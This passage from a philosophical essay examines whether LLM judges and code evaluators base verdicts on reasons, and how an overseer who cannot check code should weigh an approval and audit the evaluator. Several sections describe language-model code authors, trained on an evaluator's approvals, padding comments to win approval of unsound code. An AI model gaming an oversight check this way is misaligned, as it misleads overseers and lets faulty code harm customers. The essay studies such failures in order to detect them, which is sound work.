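| Total with original weights | | | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Total with new weights | | | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The judge should prefer B with the original weights and A with the new ones. If its preference changes this way while the answers stay the same, the rubric determines how much each feature counts. Ezekiel's borrowed belief about his reasons had no such effect.

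Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 medical conversations, each with a response and a criterion for judging it. They had another model reverse the criterion's meaning, which should have reversed the judge's verdict on whether the response met the criterion. The verdict reversed for only 16.8 per cent of the responses by one language model and 32.2 per cent of those by another. Coin tosses would have changed the verdict about half the time, so something other than the criterion was keeping the verdicts the same.

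The judge also had trouble when the criterion stayed the same and the response changed. In 493 pairs, one response was meant to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it, but the verdicts differed as they should in only 37.7 per cent. Bagaria and colleagues admit that some of the responses or criteria may have been ambiguous or badly made. They also trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from them.

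These results concern one small model, and larger judges may follow a rubric much more closely. But even perfect rubric-following wouldn't show that a judge responds to evidence, because a new rubric usually changes the question. If a developer changes the rubric to reward brevity, the judge must pick the shorter good answer, but it has no new evidence about which answer is correct. The developer could test its response to evidence by keeping the rubric and adding a fact, such as that Jane keeps no apples for herself.

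A judge that passed both tests would lack two of Lyons's marks, because its standards would not be encapsulated from what it reads and would change without slow training. It would avoid opacity only if its assessments drove its verdicts. Otherwise, the assessments would reveal little about what the verdicts depended on.

The remaining mark is the absence of tension between conflicting states. A written text can contain such tension, because each new sentence depends on the earlier ones. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* gives an example in which a language model starts to answer from a fact that researchers had inserted, then retracts this and answers from the information it had before the edit. A judge that wrote "Step 3 is wrong", checked the step and withdrew the criticism would resolve a conflict in much the same way. Lyons's procedure for finding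 a person's own beliefs starts from a conscious belief, which the judge would still lack. But if the procedure started from the verdict instead, it would now find statements that can conflict with the verdict and change it.

The assumptions in the judge's weights would remain outside this set. A judge might write that length doesn't matter, correct itself whenever an assessment praised length, and still favour the longer answer. The written statement could then be one of the judge's own beliefs, but the preference for length would be subpersonal, like the visual system's assumption about light.

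## An overseer who cannot check the code: what the choice of account changes

Nora runs a payments system. A language model has written a 4,000-line change to it, which she must accept or reject. She can't check the code, so her only evidence is an evaluator's approval. If the code is unsound, meaning it has a serious fault, it could charge thousands of customers twice.

If Nora accepts the change because the evaluator approved it, she will believe the code is sound. How the approval could justify that belief depends on whether the evaluator is more like a witness or an instrument.

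### A witness or an instrument

Suppose Nora's colleague Paul had read the change and told her it was sound. Many philosophers think that if he has good reasons and she has no reason to doubt him, she inherits his justification, even if she couldn't repeat any of his reasons. So the basis of Paul's belief matters to her. If he liked the layout and read no further, he has no justification for her to inherit. A thermometer has no justification to pass on, but people can still rely on it if they have grounds for thinking its readings are accurate.

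Grindrod's *Computational Beliefs* (2019) treats machine-learning systems as instruments. He argues that Google Maps can't testify when it reports a traffic jam, because it has no beliefs in any ordinary sense and no intention to communicate. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, think we have a default right to believe what people tell us, because statements presented as true normally come from a rational source. Grindrod doubts that this right extends to apps. In his example, an app turns up on Bertrand's phone and reports that someone in California has read his paper and wasn't impressed, but it gives no information about how it works or how accurate it is. Bertrand surely isn't justified in believing the report without further reason to think the app reliable.

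Grindrod suggests several sources for such a reason. A user may have found the app right many times, a trusted friend or the maker may vouch for it, or the user may reason that a company wouldn't have released an unreliable app. Nora's own experience is less useful than a driver's. A driver soon discovers whether there is a traffic jam, but a fault in code can stay hidden for years, so an evaluator that approves bad code may seem to be right every time.

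Other philosophers want a category between witness and instrument. Freiman (2024) proposes "AI-testimony", which requires that the output have propositional content, that no other human be directly involved in producing and delivering it, and that it strike people as similar to a human's. A reason-writing judge could meet all three conditions. But they concern the form of the output and how people experience it, so meeting them doesn't ensure any justification for Nora to inherit. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with both of the usual categories and proposes a classification that doesn't focus on the properties of the AI.

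The choice of basing account also affects whether an evaluator could be a witness. In *On Justifying and Being Justified* (2004), Leite's test is whether the source can take responsibility for a claim. He says we may rely on a dog as we rely on an instrument, but a dog can't be entitled to invite us to believe something on its assurance. He would presumably say the same of a scalar reward model. Someone who accepts a causal account could allow that the model's verdict rests on good reasons, but the model still wouldn't be telling Nora anything. On Goldman's theory, the verdict may be justified, but only because the process behind it is reliable, so inheriting that justification would give Nora little that she couldn't get from a good instrument.

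### An instrument that nobody fully understands

Someone who doesn't know how a thermometer works can ask people who do. Grindrod points out that users of learned algorithms can't do this, because nobody can follow how millions of weights produce a particular output. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, Koskinen therefore calls reliance on such systems blind. She contrasts it with trust between scientists, who can take responsibility for their actions.

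Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, compares neural networks with two kinds of instrument. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their lenses magnified, but glass bends light the same way every time, so they could find out by trial where a telescope was dependable. A computer simulation follows a procedure its designers understand, such as a standard method for approximating the solution to an equation. A neural network differs from both, because no direct physical process connects its output with what it judges, and nobody knows the general rules it follows. Duede doesn't think it resembles a human expert either, since experts are reliable only if they have good reasons for their claims.

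He also argues that accuracy on held-out data (examples not used in training) can't by itself justify relying on a network. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the same test but behave differently in use, which researchers call *underspecification*. One code evaluator might have learned to follow what a program does, while another might have learned that careful programmers write long comments explaining their code. If careful programmers wrote all the test code, the two evaluators could get identical results.

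Duede's argument is convincing for cases unlike the test data, but less so when new cases come from the same source, since a long record of correct verdicts on one team's code is surely some evidence about the verdict on that team's next change. His doubts about looking inside networks also date from 2022, before Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a sum of separate features, though the labels on those features remain uncertain. *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, argues that explanations of opaque systems can give people public reasons for accepting their outputs, and adds that conclusions people reach without AI are never fully certain either.

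### Three ways to audit the evaluator

The accounts of justification and basing suggest different things for Nora to check.

| Account | Audit | What a pass leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Measure accuracy on held-out changes whose soundness is known | How the evaluator does on code unlike the sample, including code written to please it |
| Causal account of basing | Change one feature of the code or its comments and see whether the verdict changes | Whether other features matter too, and whether the ones that matter are good signs of soundness |
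| Doxastic account of basing | Ask the evaluator for its reasons and challenge them | Whether those reasons produced the verdict, and whether they are true |

An audit of accuracy should count sound and unsound code separately. If 80 per cent of changes are sound, an evaluator that approves everything is right 80 per cent of the time and is useless to Nora. An audit can also miss rare disasters. If one change in a thousand triggers a catastrophic mistake, a test on 500 changes has about a 61 per cent chance of including no such change. A critic of reliabilism about algorithms holds that such "statistically insignificant but serious errors" are enough to make us stop believing that an algorithm is reliable. Duran defends *computational reliabilism*, which applies reliabilist ideas to algorithms, and proposes conditions meant to prevent these errors.

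To audit what causes an evaluator's verdicts, engineers could make two kinds of edit. They could lengthen the comments without changing the code, which shouldn't affect the verdict, or insert a fault without changing the comments, which should affect it. An evaluator that passes both tests responds to something about the code itself, but perhaps only to the kinds of fault the engineers thought to insert.

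Questioning works better on a judge that writes reasons than on a scalar model, which can't answer. Leite describes how people behave when they really hold a belief for a reason, and this suggests what to ask. If the reason proves false, they give up the belief, or hedge it and look for better reasons. They also refuse to argue from the belief back to the reason. Suppose the judge approves Nora's change because "the tests cover every kind of refund". She could show it a kind of refund that the tests omit. The judge has treated its statement as a reason if it then withdraws its approval or finds another good reason, but not if it answers that the tests must cover refunds because the code is sound. She should also try some mistaken objections, since a judge that gives in to every challenge isn't responding to reasons either.

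An evaluator can justify its verdict without being articulate. Leite's example is an inarticulate mechanic who blames the fuel pump and justifies this by tapping on something and saying "Listen to that". Similarly, an evaluator that rejects a change could supply an input that makes the program fail, and Nora could test that input without understanding the code. Approvals are harder to defend this way, because one successful run can't show that a program is sound.

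### What an approval is worth

Nora can work out how far an approval should raise her confidence. Suppose that, before seeing the verdict, she gives the code a probability of 0.8 of being sound. The evaluator approves 95 per cent of sound code and 10 per cent of unsound code. Out of 1,000 such changes, it would approve 760 of the 800 sound ones and 20 of the 200 unsound ones. The probability that an approved change is sound is therefore

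P = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 0.97

Now suppose that any unsound code comes from an author who writes to please the evaluator, and that the evaluator approves 60 per cent of such code. If everything else stays the same, then

P = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86

The author need not intend to deceive anyone. Training a language model to win approvals can have the same effect, as with over-optimisation.

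The difference between 0.97 and 0.86 could change Nora's decision. Suppose that rejecting sound code wastes one day of work and accepting unsound code leads to 20 days of repairs. At 0.97, she loses about half a day on average by accepting and nearly a day by rejecting, so she should accept. At 0.86, she loses about 2.7 days on average by accepting and about 0.9 by rejecting, so she should reject. Under these assumptions, an approval is enough to justify accepting a change only if the evaluator approves fewer than 19 per cent of unsound changes.

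Knowing what the verdict rests on helps Nora tell which rate applies. Engineers could collect 100 unsound changes from before anyone wrote code to get the evaluator's approval, and find that it approves 10 of them. If they then lengthened the comments without touching the code, they might find that it approves 60. Nora would then know to look at how long the comments are and who wrote the change. If a programmer who had never heard of the evaluator wrote it, with comments of the usual length, the 10 per cent rate is a sensible guide. If the author is a language model trained on the evaluator's approvals, and its comments have been getting longer every month, she should use the 60 per cent rate.

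She may be unsure which case she is in. If she thinks that half of the unsound changes she receives are written to please, then 35 per cent of unsound changes are approved, and the probability that an approved change is sound is about 0.92, which is too low for her to accept. Even if longer comments had made no difference in the engineers' test, she couldn't assume the 10 per cent rate, because a trained author might have found some other weakness.

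### Learning that the evaluator favours long comments

Suppose Nora has been accepting approved changes for a year when she learns that the evaluator favours long comments. This discovery removes some of the support that the approvals gave her, without showing that any particular change is unsound. If a change's approval is no longer evidence that the change is sound, her confidence should return to 0.8, its level before she saw the verdict. Philosophers call such a discovery an *undercutting defeater* and distinguish it from direct evidence that a belief is false.

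Nora needn't conclude that she was unjustified all year. She may always have thought long comments were no sign of sound code, but she didn't know the evaluator relied on them. She may have been like Omar in Lyons's doorbell example, whose doubts didn't undermine his justification while he didn't know what they had to do with his vision. Now that she knows, she can't keep accepting the old code on the same grounds without further thought.

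To decide what to do with the past approvals, a reliabilist will ask how often approvals of that kind were right. If nobody was writing to please the evaluator, long comments may have been a fairly good sign of careful work, and the figure of 0.97 still holds for the year's approvals as a whole. But Nora can divide them into groups. Suppose that 320 of the 780 approved changes had long comments, and that these included all 20 unsound ones. Then about 94 per cent of the approved changes with long comments were sound, compared with 100 per cent of the rest. Nora doesn't know these figures, but she can estimate them by having experts examine a sample from each group. She should also separate the approvals issued before the authors began training on the evaluator's verdicts from those issued afterwards. Deciding which grouping determines whether an approval was justified is the generality problem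 again, but any grouping that reveals different error rates is useful to her.

On a causal account, each approval has its own basis, so Nora should examine them one by one. She can shorten the comments on every approved change and run the evaluator again. If the evaluator still approves a change, that approval may meet McCain's conditions for being based on good reasons, although Nora doesn't yet know what else it rests on. If the evaluator no longer approves the change, the original approval depended on the comments, and she should have someone review that code. The engineers should remove padding but keep comments that help show whether the code is sound, such as a warning that two functions must run in a fixed order.

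On a doxastic account, Nora should look at the evaluator's written assessments, if it produced any. If an assessment gave thorough comments as its main reason for approval, she can discount that approval and keep the others. If the assessments discussed only error handling and tests but the comments affected the verdicts, the stated reasons were at best incomplete, and Nora has less reason to believe the assessments of sparsely commented changes too. If the evaluator is a scalar model, on most doxastic accounts its verdicts were never based on reasons, so it has no doxastic justification to lose, and only Nora's own beliefs are affected.

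### Answering for the decision

Nora's manager may ask her why she accepted the change. Robert Audi and William Alston take the usual view that someone can be justified without being able to show it. Audi compares this to the way a little child can have a good character without being able to defend it. Leite disagrees about adults, and thinks that for them, being justified in a belief ordinarily consists in being able to justify it by giving good reasons and answering objections with what they already know. He compares justifying a belief to achieving checkmate, which wins the game, rather than to reporting that one has won.

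Leite's argument concerns what people commit themselves to when they give reasons. Suppose Nora says she accepted the code because the tests passed, and her manager shows her that the tests never ran. She should then change her mind or find a better reason. But if she had only been reporting what caused her belief, she could reply that she might have been wrong about the cause, so her belief might still be justified. Leite thinks allowing this reply would make it impossible to evaluate people by the reasons they sincerely give. A defender of the usual view can answer that Nora's job requires her to give her manager a better reason, and that this doesn't settle whether her belief was justified.

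Leite's requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because in some settings he accepts "I've studied the matter quite thoroughly" as an adequate defence, provided the person can overcome any reason for doubt. Nora could say that the evaluator approved the change and that it approves only 10 per cent of unsound code. But Leite also requires that her reasons actually support her belief, and that she can answer certain objections that the facts raise. If the author had learned to please the evaluator, this would count against her even if her manager didn't know about it. An audit she could order next week wouldn't help her, because she has to justify the belief with what she has now.

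Nora has more to answer for if she relies on an evaluator than if she relies on Paul. In Grindrod's example, a colleague who wrongly says that a road is clear can be blamed for saying so, but nobody has the same responsibility when Google Maps is wrong. In both cases, the driver is responsible for choosing whom or what to rely on. Nora could refer her manager to Paul for his reasons for approving the code, but if she used an evaluator, she would have to defend relying on it herself.

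A list of the features that caused the approval would help Nora, though it couldn't replace Paul. Leite distinguishes describing what produced a belief from defending it. Nora could use the list in her own defence of the verdict, but it would not be the evaluator's defence. She might say that the approval depended on how the code handles failed payments and not on the comments, and that this makes the approval a good sign that the code is sound. She would have to withdraw that defence if someone showed that the list was wrong.

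### Is the basis an idle question?

A critic could say that this attention to reasons is unnecessary. If Nora knows that the evaluator approves 10 per cent of unsound code like the code in front of her, she can calculate 0.97 without knowing whether the evaluator follows the logic or counts the comments. If she knows that the rate is 60 per cent, learning about the comments doesn't change the 0.86. *Of opaque oracles* defends a similar position about science, with AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins, as its main example. It argues that we can rely on an opaque system without trusting it, provided that researchers have convincingly established its reliability for a given context and we can trust them to have tested it properly. The critic can add that even the engineers' experiment with comments only measured reliability again, on code with longer comments.

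This objection is right when someone has measured the relevant rate, but Nora usually doesn't have it. A new language model may write code unlike anything in the test, and its faults may take months to appear. If she knows that approvals depend on comments, she can predict, before any of that code fails, that the evaluator will approve more unsound code from an author that writes longer comments. The basis of a verdict is therefore evidence about reliability in conditions that nobody has tested. Knowing the basis also helps engineers choose what to test next, since they can't test every change in how people and models write code.

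AlphaFold2 is a favourable example for the critic because proteins don't change in response to its predictions. But an evaluator used in training affects what it later has to judge, so relying on its record of past accuracy may make that record out of date.

Knowing the basis of a verdict also helps Nora combine it with others. Suppose a second evaluator with the same approval rates approves her change. If the two evaluators make independent mistakes, the probability that the code is sound rises from 0.97 to about 0.997. But if both respond to the comments, they will tend to approve the same unsound changes, and the second approval may add almost no evidence. Researchers could measure how often the two make the same mistakes without knowing the basis of their verdicts, but only for kinds of code on which both have already been tested.

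The reply is limited because an evaluator's basis in tested cases is a fallible guide to its basis in new ones. For example, an evaluator that relies on comments in one programming language may rely on something else in another. The reply also doesn't make every dispute about basing important to Nora. She needs to know which features affect a verdict and when they would stop affecting it. If two philosophers agree about this and disagree only about whether to call the relation "basing", she has no reason to wait for them to settle it.

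Some of the philosophical distinctions affect what Nora should expect from an evaluator. For example, an evaluator that treats long comments as a sign of care, instead of merely scoring longer texts higher, might give them less credit when told that a program adds them automatically. Whether an evaluator has something like a meta-belief therefore matters where the answer would help predict its verdicts. If Nora could treat the evaluator as a witness, it would matter much more whether its verdicts are justified in any sense beyond being reliable. But she would first need some reason to think that it has justification to pass on and can answer for what it tells her. Until she has one, she should rely on it as an instrument and study the basis of its verdicts to find out where it is likely to fail.
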